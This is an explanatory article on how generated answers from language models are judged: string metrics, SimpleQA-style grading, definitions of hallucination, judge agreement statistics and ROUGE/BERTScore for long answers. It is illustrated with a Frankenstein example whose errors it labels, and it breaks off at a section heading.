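# Judging generated answers: correctness, support by sources, and fabrication in the outputs of language models

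## Generated answers and what it means to judge one

In generative question answering, a machine composes the answer to a question. The machine is nearly always a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. People now ask these models about law, medicine, history and the contents of their own files. The answers are fluent and often several paragraphs long. The judge of an answer may be an expert, an ordinary reader, a program that compares strings of characters, or a second language model.

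### From fixed choices to composed text

Earlier tests of question answering were easy to grade because they restricted the answer. *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019), a survey, compares four kinds of task: filling a blank, picking an option, copying a span from a passage, and answering freely. In span extraction, the system must return an unbroken run of words from the passage. A passage of n words contains n(n+1)/2 such runs, so 100 words allow 5,050 possible answers, and a program can compare the chosen run with the one the test's makers marked as correct. Free answering has no fixed set of possible answers, and the survey rates it the most complicated of the four tasks and the closest to real use. A second survey, *QA Dataset Explosion* (2021), also calls multiple-choice questions straightforward to grade, in contrast to free-form answers.

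Composed answers now come about in three settings, and each gives a judge different things to check.

A model can answer from parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from training alone. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The FACTS Leaderboard* with 2,104 short questions and no access to search. They assumed that every model's training text included Wikipedia, so they kept only questions whose answers appear there. A judge can assess whether such an answer is true, but has no document to compare it with.

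In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program fetches passages from a collection, and the system adds them to the model's input along with the question. A judge can then check whether the answer follows from those passages, as well as whether it is correct. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that a test with only a stored answer lets a judge check correctness, while checking support requires marked evidence or claims. A score for correctness alone also does not distinguish between a search that failed to find the evidence and a model that received the evidence but ignored it.

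The newest systems to be judged are agents that run their own searches. Older pipelines follow steps that a designer fixed in advance, whereas in an agent, as Tang and colleagues define it, the model controls at run time whether to search, what to search for, and how often. Models in the search part of the FACTS tests averaged between three and five searches per question. Agents built for longer research tasks often make more than 20, according to *AgentIR* (2026). Someone who judges only the final answer sees none of these searches, and so can't tell which ones mattered or whether the agent stopped too early.

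A model's accuracy in one setting is a poor guide to its accuracy in another. Among the late-2025 models that Cheng and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 63.2% of the memory questions correctly and Claude 4.5 Opus answered 30.6%. With search, Claude did better, with 73.2% correct to Gemini's 63.9%. The two tests use different questions, so scores on one can't be compared with scores on the other, but a harder set of questions would not by itself reverse the models' order.

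### Frankenstein in four sentences

Take the question "Who wrote Frankenstein, and when was it first published?" Suppose a system retrieves this passage:

> Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* first came out in March 1818, in three volumes. In 1831 another publisher brought out a one-volume edition, for which Shelley had rewritten much of the book.

The model then composes this answer:

> Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*. The first edition did not carry her name. It came out in March 1818. The publisher printed 2,000 copies of it.

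The sentence about Mary Shelley is true, and the passage supports it. The sentence about the missing name is also true. *Frankenstein and anonymous authorship in eighteenth-century Britain* (Vareschi, 2019) notes that her name does not appear on the 1818 title page. The retrieved passage does not mention this, so the model must have supplied it from training.

The passage supports a publication date of March 1818, but that date is wrong. Vareschi puts publication in January, as does a page on the novel from the University of Pennsylvania. The error is plausible, since the description of a modern edition on Chicago Reference's *Frankenstein, or the Modern Prometheus* also gives March. A source can also be wrong about the author, the other half of the question. Walter Scott, reviewing the novel in 1818, wrote that it "is said to be written by Mr Percy Bysshe Shelley", and Mary Shelley later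 wrote to correct him.

The real print run was 500 copies, and the model made up the figure of 2,000. We assume in this example that the model never saw the larger figure in training and simply produced a number where one would fit. This is fabrication, which means specific content with no basis in a source or in anything the model reliably learned.

### Why the verdict is hard to give

Very different wordings can answer the question. "Mary Shelley, 1818" is one answer, and a paragraph about a wet summer near Geneva that mentions both facts in passing is another. Test designers often avoid this problem by choosing their questions carefully. Cheng and colleagues limited their memory test to questions about a single fact, with one distinct answer that will not change over time. The Frankenstein question would fail the first condition because it asks for two facts. Even these rules leave some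 room for variation. The stored answer for the boiling point of triphosgene is 206 °C, but anything from 203 to 206 °C is acceptable.

Longer answers are even harder to judge, because there is no single text that a good one should resemble. One may explain the anonymous title page and another the revisions of 1831, and either could serve a reader well. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) attributes the difficulty of evaluating research agents' long reports to the lack of reference answers (stored answers to compare with). The difficulty predates such agents. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields to choose between pairs of long answers and explain their choices. No automatic metric available at the time predicted which answer the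 experts would prefer, though some tracked narrower qualities such as coherence.

The judge also has to know the subject or have time to learn it. A reader who checks the March date against the passage will accept it, and only someone who knows the book's history or looks further will object. Checking claims in specialised fields takes a long time. For *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of long conversations in law, medicine, research and coding, two postgraduates needed about ten hours to check some 120 claims about research papers.

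Invented text reads like true text. "The publisher printed 2,000 copies of it" has the same grammar as the sentence about the title page and sounds just as certain. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, observe that current models are fluent by default, so surface plausibility barely helps readers tell true text from false, and a confident error gives them no cue to check. A citation can make an error even harder to notice. Fan and colleagues give the example of a cited claim that SimpleQA, a well-known set of factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge. The cited paper exists and the reference to it is accurate, so a reader would have to open the paper to find that SimpleQA requires answers that do *not* change over time.

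### Three senses of "hallucination"

The common word for all these failures is "hallucination", and it has at least three meanings. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how these meanings developed. Researchers in machine translation first used the word for output unrelated to the sentence being translated. In work on summarisation, it came to cover anything the input document does not support, even if it is true. As models began answering without a document, many writers used it for false statements about the world.

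The same answer can be acceptable in one of these senses and not in another. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summaries might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while someone who works on general questions might not. In a clearer example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the input says Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the input.

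Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *HalluLens* for a further sense of "hallucination", meaning output that is inconsistent with the model's input or training data. They treat falsehood about the world separately, as a matter of factuality. In their example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Olympics after the 2024 Paris Games. It names Tokyo, which is out of date and therefore false, but consistent with its training data.

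This separation is useful because the remedies differ. A model that declines to answer when unsure will fabricate less without knowing any more. But the separation is hard to test, because outsiders seldom know what a model's training data contained. Bang and colleagues build their questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on. Fan and colleagues object that a long answer may draw on other texts, so a conflict with a Wikipedia article does not establish a conflict with the training data. They instead ask models for citations and check those, which is a practical test but departs somewhat from the definition.

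Assuming the model learned about the anonymous title page in training, the three senses apply differently to the Frankenstein answer, as follows.

| Sentence | False about the world? | Unsupported by the passage? | Inconsistent with what the model learned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Shelley wrote it | No | No | No |
| First edition without her name | No | Yes | No |
| Came out in March 1818 | Yes | No | Depends on the training texts |
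| 2,000 copies | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A judge checking whether sentences are true and a judge checking whether the sources support them would each report that half the sentences are hallucinated, but the only sentences both would flag are the 2,000 copies.

Liu and colleagues propose to tidy this up with one definition that has adjustable parts. An evaluator first specifies a reference world W (a document, a database, the real world) and a policy P for settling conflicts between sources. Each claim c in the output y, given the input x, then comes out true, false or unknown, and y hallucinates if at least one claim is false:

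∃ c ∈ C(y) such that T(x, c) = false, under W and P,

where C(y) is the set of claims in y and T is the function that assigns the verdicts. The merit of this is that it forces the choice of world into the open. It does not make every older sense fall out automatically, though. With the retrieved passage as the whole reference world, the 2,000 copies come out as unknown, since the passage contains nothing about the print run, and an unknown claim is not a hallucination under the definition. To condemn it, the evaluator must add a rule that the passage is complete, and that rule would condemn the true sentence about the title page as well.

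Researchers do not seem close to agreeing on what "hallucination" means. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a survey of fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent usage. Kim and colleagues want to reserve the term for confident errors, so a wrong answer such as "I'm not sure, perhaps March" would not count. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, but only four had made that distinction in their own work. It is safer to name the fault by calling an answer false, unsupported by a given source, or fabricated.

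### Measuring the judge

Any judge makes mistakes, and a few standard quantities describe how many and what kind. Suppose an expert and a model judge each look for false sentences among the same 100, and we treat the expert's verdicts as correct. The counts in this example are invented.

| | Expert: faulty | Expert: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| Judge passes | 6 | 72 | 78 |
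| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of sentences on which the two verdicts match, here (14 + 72)/100, or 86%. This is only six percentage points higher than the agreement a judge would reach by passing every sentence without reading it, because the expert considered 80 of the 100 sentences sound.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It asks how much agreement would arise by chance if both parties kept their overall rates of flagging but distributed their flags independently. The expert marks 20% as faulty and the judge 22%, so they would coincide on "faulty" 0.20 × 0.22 = 4.4% of the time and on "sound" 0.80 × 0.78 = 62.4% of the time, 66.8% in all. With p_o for observed agreement and p_e for chance agreement,

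κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.86 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668) ≈ 0.58.

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the judge that passes everything would get. Many studies report only raw agreement. Fan and colleagues report that their model judge matched human verdicts about whether the cited source supported the claim on 87.9% of claims, while the two humans matched each other on 92.5%. The comparison with the humans is useful, but readers can't tell from the percentages alone how much of the agreement is due to chance.

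Kappa still mixes two kinds of error that may matter very differently to a user. Sensitivity is the share of faulty items that the judge flags, 14 of 20 or 70%. Specificity is the share of sound items that it passes, 72 of 80 or 90%. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is only 14 of 22, or 64%, because sound items are so much more common that even a low rate of false alarms produces many of them. Real judges show the same pattern. In the FACTS tests that use questions about images, the model judge had a sensitivity of 78.3%, a specificity of 82.3% and a precision of 63.4% for contradictions. The errors also distort any overall rate taken from the judge's flags (22% in the first example, against a true 20%), although an evaluator who knows the sensitivity and specificity can correct for that.

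Some detectors score how suspect each item is but don't set a threshold for flagging it. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well such scores rank the items. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen faulty item scores as more suspect than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a detector gives the sentence about Mary Shelley 0.05, the missing name 0.40, the March date 0.20 and the 2,000 copies 0.70. Two sentences are false and two are true, which makes four pairs. The false sentence has the higher score in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. In the fourth pair, the March date, an error that sounds ordinary, scores below the missing name, which is true. Whoever deploys the detector still has to pick a threshold. Flagging everything above 0.15 catches both false sentences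 but also flags a true one, while flagging only above 0.50 flags no true sentences but misses the date.

Testing a judge or a metric in this way, usually against careful human verdicts on the same answers, is called meta-evaluation. Xu and colleagues did this when they compared automatic metrics with expert preferences. The result of a meta-evaluation depends on what the humans were asked to decide. Suppose an expert marks the four Frankenstein sentences for truth, a model judge marks them for support by the passage, and neither makes a mistake. They agree on the sentences about Mary Shelley and the 2,000 copies and disagree on the other two. Raw agreement and chance agreement are both 50%, so kappa is zero.

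## When a short answer counts as correct

Two answers to a question are equivalent if they both give the same information that the question asks for. If the question is who wrote *Frankenstein*, "Mary Shelley" and "It was written by Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley" are equivalent, but "Percy Shelley" is not equivalent to either. "1818" and "January 1818" are equivalent if the question asks for the year, but not if it asks for the month.

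In tests of short answers, a model's answer counts as correct if it is equivalent to the reference answer. Correctness in this sense is not quite the same as truth, since the reference may be wrong.

Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, argue that a correct answer must be able to replace the reference, but the reference need not be able to replace the answer. They require the answer to contain at least the same relevant information as the reference and to add nothing misleading or excessively superfluous. In one of their examples, the question is why Warsaw's flora is so rich in species, and the reference is just "location". An answer explaining that the city lies where several large floral regions meet can replace "location", but the reverse swap would lose information.

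### Counting shared words

For years researchers approximated equivalence by comparing strings. Exact match is the strictest version:

EM(c, A) = 1 if c ∈ A, and 0 otherwise,

where c is the model's answer and A is the set of reference answers. Scoring programs usually convert both to lower case and drop punctuation and articles first.

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words, or tokens. Let |r| and |c| be the number of words in the reference and in the answer, and |r ∩ c| the number they share. Precision P is the shared fraction of the answer, |r ∩ c|/|c|, and recall R is the shared fraction of the reference, |r ∩ c|/|r|. Then

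F1 = 2PR/(P + R) = 2|r ∩ c|/(|r| + |c|).

If a question has several references, the highest score counts. With "Mary Shelley" as the only reference, four possible answers score as follows.

| Answer | Right? | Exact match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Shelley | Yes | 1 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1.00 |
| It was written by Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley | Yes | 0 | 2/7 | 2/2 | 0.44 |
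| Percy Shelley | No | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Percy Shelley, not Mary Shelley | No | 0 | 2/5 | 2/2 | 0.57 |

The full sentence loses credit for its five extra words, and the answer naming the wrong husband gets credit for his surname. Any threshold low enough to accept the full sentence also accepts both wrong answers.

Bulian and colleagues collected real cases of the same kind. "P is not equal to NP" scores above 0.8 against the reference "NP is not equal to co-NP", which is a different mathematical statement. "He never graduated from the university" scores zero against the reference "no". They also object that a scale from 0 to 1 suggests degrees of correctness that don't exist, as if an answer scoring 0.6 were twice as correct as one scoring 0.3.

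How much this matters depends on the test. In *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation*, Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2019) found F1 reasonable when systems copy spans from a passage, though not for every type of answer. The metrics then in use also worked well on existing free-response tests, but they worked poorly on multiple-choice questions that the researchers had converted to free response. The researchers worried that weak metrics discourage people from building harder tests. BERTScore, which compares words using numerical representations from a language model, did not match human judgments any better. The following year, the same group released *MOCHA*, a collection of human correctness ratings for training and testing better metrics.

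One fix was to give some words more weight than others. *KPQA* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the reference answer is that a hypothesis test has four steps, and the generated answer is that it has seven. Seven of the generated answer's nine words appear in the reference, so its BLEU-1 score, which here is just that fraction, is 0.778. Human raters gave the answer 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lee and colleagues trained a model to predict which words in an answer sentence answer the question, and used its probabilities as weights in the word count. This lowered the score to 0.057. On a set of questions with sentence-length answers, the weighting raised BLEU-1's correlation with human ratings from 0.35 to 0.68.

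Weighting also raises the Frankenstein sentence's score. If the three words of the name count equally and the other four have zero weight, its precision becomes 2/3 and its F1 0.80, well above the score for "Percy Shelley". But "Percy Shelley" still scores 0.50, because the method gives half credit for matching half the name.

Bulian and colleagues instead trained a model to judge whether answers are equivalent. They collected over 23,000 human ratings of answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, and the raters accepted 55% of the answers that had failed exact match. The resulting measure, BEM, takes the question, the reference and the candidate answer as input. It agreed with the raters on about 90% of test pairs, compared with 83% for F1 with a tuned threshold. However, when a generative model added a more exact date or a middle name, BEM generally accepted the answer whether or not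 anything supported the addition. If the reference were "Mary Shelley", it would probably accept both "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley" and a version with an invented middle name. This weakness comes from its training data, in which every answer was copied from a passage.

### Right answers marked wrong

A known weakness of exact match became serious when language models began answering in sentences. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, checked the answers of 12 systems to 301 questions by hand. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgment. When its prompt included 64 sample questions and answers, its exact-match score rose to 33.9%, but its human score rose only to 75.8%. Much of the exact-match gain must therefore have come from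 learning the expected style of answer. With the samples, InstructGPT ranked best of the 12 systems by human judgment and second worst by exact match.

The checkers accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. Half were the same answer in different words, such as "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" for "B. R. Ambedkar". Another fifth answered questions that had several acceptable answers, only some of which the test's makers had listed, and 15% were either more specific or less specific than the reference answer. BEM accepted over half of the 493. It also accepted 18 wrong answers from InstructGPT that contained claims the checkers could not trace to any source, and it ranked the two versions of the model in the wrong order.

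A looser rule accepts any answer that contains the reference. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used this rule for language models and kept exact match for an older system that gave bare answers. On one set of questions, the older system scored 56.1% by exact match and 68.4% by human verdict, so exact match rejected correct answers even when they were short. The looser rule still missed "September 8, 2010" when the reference was "8 September 2010". It can also accept wrong answers, such as "Percy Shelley, not Mary Shelley" when the reference is "Mary Shelley". On a second set of questions, it gave Microsoft's Bing Chat a score of 81.6%, while human checkers gave it 73.1%.

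Human accuracy has a slightly different meaning in these two studies. Kamalloo and colleagues showed their checkers only the question and an answer and let them search for evidence, which comes closer to measuring whether the answer is true. Wang and colleagues judged answers against the references, and kept some references they knew contained factual errors, so their procedure measures whether an answer is equivalent to the reference. Newer work tries to write down the rules for accepting an answer. Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) took guidelines from human quiz contests, because automatic metrics that need little computation still disagreed with people about wordy answers from language models.

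### Correct, incorrect or not attempted

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, addresses the problem by restricting the questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes its 4,326 questions, each meant to have a single indisputable answer that won't change. Question writers had to ask "what year" or "what date" rather than "when", and "which city" rather than "where". Under these rules, the second half of the Frankenstein question would become "In what year was *Frankenstein* first published?"

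A language model compares each answer with the reference and assigns one of three grades. An answer is graded correct if it fully contains the reference and does not contradict it. It is graded incorrect if it contradicts the reference in any way, even if the contradiction is hedged. It is graded not attempted if it neither fully contains the reference nor contradicts it. With "1818" as the reference, "It came out in 1818, in three volumes" is correct, "I think it was 1831, but I'm not sure" is incorrect, and "You would have to look that up" is not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers, 100 from each category, and disagreed with the grader on two.

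The third category separates a model that gives wrong answers from one that gives none. SimpleQA's summary score, another F-score, is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. This score can hide the difference between the two kinds of model. On a revised version of the test, Claude Opus 4 scored 28.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 28.2, but Claude attempted about a third of the questions and got 54% of those right, while Gemini attempted nearly all of them and got 29% right. Which model is preferable depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

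Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) produced that revised version, *SimpleQA Verified*, which cuts the set to 1,000 questions. Most of the questions they removed were not wrong. They dropped 1,662 that shared a source page with another question or were very similar to one (119 of the originals were about when various Colombian municipalities were founded). They removed another 809 because the source websites had restricted AI companies' use of their content, and 637 to balance the subjects and types of answer. Finally, they removed 73 that were too easy for leading models.

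The remaining 145 removals concern correctness, because these questions had ambiguous wording or conflicting sources. They made up 12% of the 1,218 questions left at that stage, while Wei and colleagues had estimated an error rate of about 3% for the whole set. The two figures come from different checks, but part of the gap may be due to how Haas and colleagues chose among similar questions. They preferred questions that three leading models had all answered incorrectly, and models are especially likely to be marked wrong when the reference answer is faulty.

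They also changed what counts as a match for a number. The original grader required agreement to the last significant figure of the reference. The new references give a range, usually exact for small counts, about 1% either way for medium quantities and about 5% for very large ones. For example, the reference for the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 is 8,282, and the grader now accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. The ranges do not always fit the question's wording. One question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, but the grader accepts any figure within about 105,000 of the reference.

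### Scoring a list

A single grade is too coarse for a question with several answers, because one omission makes the whole response wrong. In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) wrote 9,045 questions whose reference answers are lists of three to ten elements, and scored each element separately. They found that a model judge shown a whole list tends to accept it if most of it looks plausible.

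To decide which element of the answer to compare with which element of the reference, their program first computes the word overlap between every possible pair. It then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total overlap, a standard optimisation problem called linear sum assignment, which can be solved without trying every pairing. A model judge then rules on each matched pair. For two lists of four elements, this takes four verdicts instead of the 16 needed to compare every possible pair. Any element left over counts as incorrect. Word overlap is a poor test of correctness, as seen in the Frankenstein scores, but it works well for pairing, and in a human check it aligned 99.7% of elements properly.

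Precision is the share of the model's elements that the judge accepts, and recall is the share of the reference's elements that the model supplied. One question asks which films won a South African award between 2017 and 2022. The model names three of the four winners and adds a film that was only nominated, so precision and recall are both 3/4 and F1 is 0.75. Another question asks which of Dua Lipa's works were nominated for a choreography award, and in which years. A model that gives two of the four nominations and nothing false has a precision of 1, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.67. For the 14.6% of questions where order matters, a stricter version pairs elements by position. A model that names the right four winners of a games award but swaps the first two then scores 0.5 instead of 1.0.

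These scores have a correlation of 0.965 with scores based on human grading, but they depend on the answer's layout as well as the model's knowledge. A model that listed three undefeated basketball teams and then described their tournament results in a closing sentence got no credit for the results because they were outside the list. Missing knowledge still seems to be the main obstacle, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored 34.6 from memory and 84.7 when given the Wikipedia page behind each question.

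### Hard cases

An answer can be more precise than the reference. In the earlier example, the model's date was March 1818, but the book came out in January. Under SimpleQA's definitions, "March 1818" is correct if the reference is "1818", since it contains the reference and does not contradict it, but incorrect if the reference is "January 1818". A question that asks for the year at least makes clear that the month is extra. Haas and colleagues had to correct several references that were more or less precise than the question required.

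Evaluators disagree about answers that are less precise than the reference. Kamalloo and colleagues list "the 16th century" as an acceptable match for "1524". SimpleQA's definitions would class the same answer as "not attempted", because it is compatible with the reference but does not contain it. The definition of equivalence supports the stricter reading whenever the question asks for a year.

Suppose a model answers "Mary Shelley, and the publisher printed 2,000 copies", where the name is right but the print run is false. Haas and colleagues tell their grader to ignore anything beyond the direct answer unless it contradicts the reference, so this answer counts as correct. ListQA's grading instructions treat additions that the judge can't check against the reference as errors, which would penalise the true figure of 500 as well as the false 2,000. The instructions' examples are inconsistent,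 though. One answer marked correct adds a birthday that is not in the reference, while one marked incorrect adds an American footballer's career statistics. Bulian and colleagues' definition excludes misleading additions, but a judge who has only the reference can't tell which additions are misleading. Ignoring the addition is reasonable when testing whether the model knows the author, but the grade then doesn't show whether the whole answer is correct.

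Some questions have more than one right answer because they are ambiguous. Wei and colleagues found one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying whether by road or by air. Another asked when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at a particular exhibition, where it had appeared in both 2014 and 2015. Graders can also mark a sensible answer wrong when the question is ambiguous. Wang and colleagues asked where the greasers live in the novel *The Outsiders*, with "Tulsa, Oklahoma" as the reference answer. A model that placed them on the East Side of town was graded incorrect, although they live on the East Side of Tulsa. Test makers can rewrite or remove such questions, or store several reference answers. Kamalloo and colleagues' two human checkers disagreed on 13.6% of answers, mostly for questions that were ambiguous, asked for a list or depended on the date.

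A reference answer can also be wrong because it has become outdated. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran cite a finding that between 24% and 64% of time-sensitive items in popular factual tests already had outdated references. A model with equally outdated knowledge gets credit for them. Lists are more likely to become outdated because every element must stay valid. If each element independently has a 98% chance of remaining right, a list of five has only a 90% chance. Cheng and colleagues keep some answers fixed by putting a date in the question, such as "Who was the US president in 1995?" An answer's wording can also become outdated. Bulian and colleagues point out that "February 2022" and "4 months ago" are equivalent answers to a question about the last Olympics only in June 2022.

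A question may also assume something false. If someone asks in which year Percy Shelley published *Frankenstein*, and the reference is "1818", a good answer would be that Mary Shelley wrote it and that it came out in 1818. Haas and colleagues' grader would accept this, since their instructions allow corrections to the question. But a model that replied only that Percy Shelley did not write the book would get "not attempted", even though it had corrected the most important error. A fair test of false assumptions needs a reference that names the assumption, because otherwise the grader can't distinguish a justified objection from an evasion. Haas and colleagues found that their original grader graded such a case inconsistently. A model had replied that a television series never states how many years a character had worked in his department, while the reference answer was seven.

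Finally, the reference may be wrong. One test that Kamalloo and colleagues used gave the K'iche', a Maya people, as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, so it counted the correct answer, Mestizos, as wrong. To estimate how common such faults are in SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions. The grader marked 56 of those answers incorrect. Of these, 15 were the grader's mistakes and 13 were the person's, leaving 28 questions with real faults. An audit of 481 ListQA questions found errors in eight, or 1.7%. That audit checked each reference against the Wikipedia table it came from, so it would not detect valid elements missing from the table. A model that named one would lose credit.

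A few faulty references matter much more once models do well. Suppose 3% of references are wrong, and a right answer to those questions is always marked wrong. Faulty references then account for about 2% of the answers marked wrong for a model that is right 40% of the time, and about 60% for a model that is right 98% of the time. A model judge might avoid some of these errors by overriding the reference, but it could also override references that are right.

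## When a long answer counts as good

A paragraph-length answer can go wrong in more ways than a short one, so evaluators usually judge several qualities separately. An answer is complete if it addresses every part of the question and includes what the reader needs to understand it. It is relevant if its content bears on the question, accurate if its claims are true, and clear if the intended reader can follow it.

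These qualities can pull apart, as in three possible answers to the Frankenstein question:

> A. Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*.
>
> B. Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*. It came out in March 1818, and the publisher printed 2,000 copies.
>
> C. Walter Scott reviewed the novel in 1818, the year it first came out, and repeated a report that Percy Shelley had written it. Mary Shelley, the real author, wrote to correct him. A one-volume edition followed in 1831.

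Answer A is accurate but incomplete. Answer B covers both parts of the question and is easy to read, but the month and the print run are wrong. Answer C contains the full answer and nothing false, but most of it is irrelevant, and the reader has to search for the author's name. Giving each answer a single quality score means weighing these faults against one another, and people will weigh them differently.

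Generated answers can score much higher on accuracy than on completeness. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used criteria written by physicians to grade nearly 3,500 of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, on health questions. The summaries earned 54.2% of the available accuracy points and only 21.6% of the completeness points.

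### Comparing paragraphs with a reference

The first automatic scores for long answers compared them with a reference answer, much as token F1 does for short ones. ROUGE is a family of such measures, which researchers took over from work on summarisation. The version they used most for long answers, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. The score is token F1 with the length of that sequence, L, in place of the number of shared words (|r| and |c| are again the lengths of the reference and the answer):

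F = 2L/(|r| + |c|).

The reference "Mary Shelley wrote Frankenstein and it was first published in 1818" has 11 words. An answer that changes "Mary" to "Percy" and "1818" to "1831" gets both facts wrong but keeps the other nine words in order, so it scores 18/22, or 0.82. The answer "The novel came out in 1818 and its author was Mary Shelley" gets both facts right but scores 4/23, or 0.17.

Embedding similarity is meant to compare meanings instead. A language model turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. The similarity of two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them, u·v/(‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 when they point the same way. BERTScore matches each word with the most similar word in the other text, averages the similarities in each direction to get precision and recall, and combines the two. It can therefore count "author" as similar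 to "wrote" in the reference. But "1818" and "1831" are both years and occur in similar sentences, so their vectors may also be close, and a wrong date may lower the score very little.

### What the scores missed

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, showed how misleading ROUGE-L could be. They built a system for ELI5, a set of questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The system retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs, wrote an answer with them in its input, and took first place on the public leaderboard. They then replaced the retrieved paragraphs with random ones, and ROUGE-L fell only from 24.4 to 24.2 (on a scale of 100). Human readers preferred the answers written with the retrieved paragraphs 40% of the time and those written with random ones 33% of the time, and called the rest ties. With a setting that made the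 wording more varied, they slightly preferred the random version. The best system on the leaderboard was barely using what it retrieved. Part of the reason may be that 81% of a sample of test questions had a close paraphrase in the training data, so the system could often answer without using the retrieved paragraphs.

The scores also ranked answers badly. Copying the question five times scored 16.9, while RAG, an established retrieval system, scored 14.1. On another part of the data, the longest human answer to each question scored 21.2 against the other human answers, below the system's 24.4. But readers who compared the two chose the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%.

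The readers in Krishna and colleagues' study were mostly computer science postgraduates, who found many of the topics unfamiliar and spent about two minutes on each pair. The experts whom Xu and colleagues hired two years later spent 15 to 30 minutes per question. They compared either two human answers from Reddit or a human answer and one from a GPT-3 model. They still often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.40 in economics, 0.50 in physics, 0.52 in biology and 0.65 in history. The other three fields had only one expert each.

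Xu and colleagues attributed the disagreement to experts valuing different qualities, not to a failure of judgment. They compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 from non-specialist workers in an earlier OpenAI project. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the non-specialists 20 times. Completeness decided the choice for 12 experts and six non-specialists. One expert preferred an answer that gave both hormonal and environmental causes of baldness to one that gave a single theory, while noting that both left out genetics. The non-specialists more often wanted answers to be short and specific, qualities that are easier to judge without knowing the subject. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups.

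None of the automatic metrics agreed with the experts nearly as often as the experts agreed with one another. Two experts who saw the same pair of answers chose the same one about 80% of the time. Always picking the longer answer matched an expert's choice 68% of the time, compared with 58% for ROUGE and 57% for BERTScore, on slightly fewer pairs. Even a GPT-3 model that the researchers had trained on thousands of human preferences matched only 69% of the time.

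By 2025 language models had become the usual alternative. Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, collected 5,236 answers from seven models and had people rate 2,079 of them for correctness and informativeness. They then measured each metric's rank correlation with the human ratings, which is 1 if both put the answers in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

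| Type of question | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | GPT-4o with detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, from Wikipedia | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Factual but ambiguous | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Open-ended, from Yahoo! Answers | −0.08 | −0.24 | 0.85 |

Comparing texts works tolerably when a question has a fairly fixed answer, but it becomes useless or even misleading when many different answers would be acceptable. Among the open-ended questions, the model judges performed worst on those that called for evidence or personal experience.

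ROUGE-L and BERTScore fell as answers grew longer. Krishna and colleagues had found the opposite for ROUGE-L, but both results can hold because extra words can raise recall while an answer is shorter than its reference, and they lower precision once it has covered what the reference contains. Model judges tended to give longer answers higher marks. Longer answers may deserve them, but on the open-ended questions the judges' marks rose more steeply with length than human ratings did. Xian and colleagues write in their introduction that model judges have no significant length bias, but their detailed results and conclusion contradict this. GPT-4o also tended to favour answers with rarer words when given detailed instructions.

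### Nuggets

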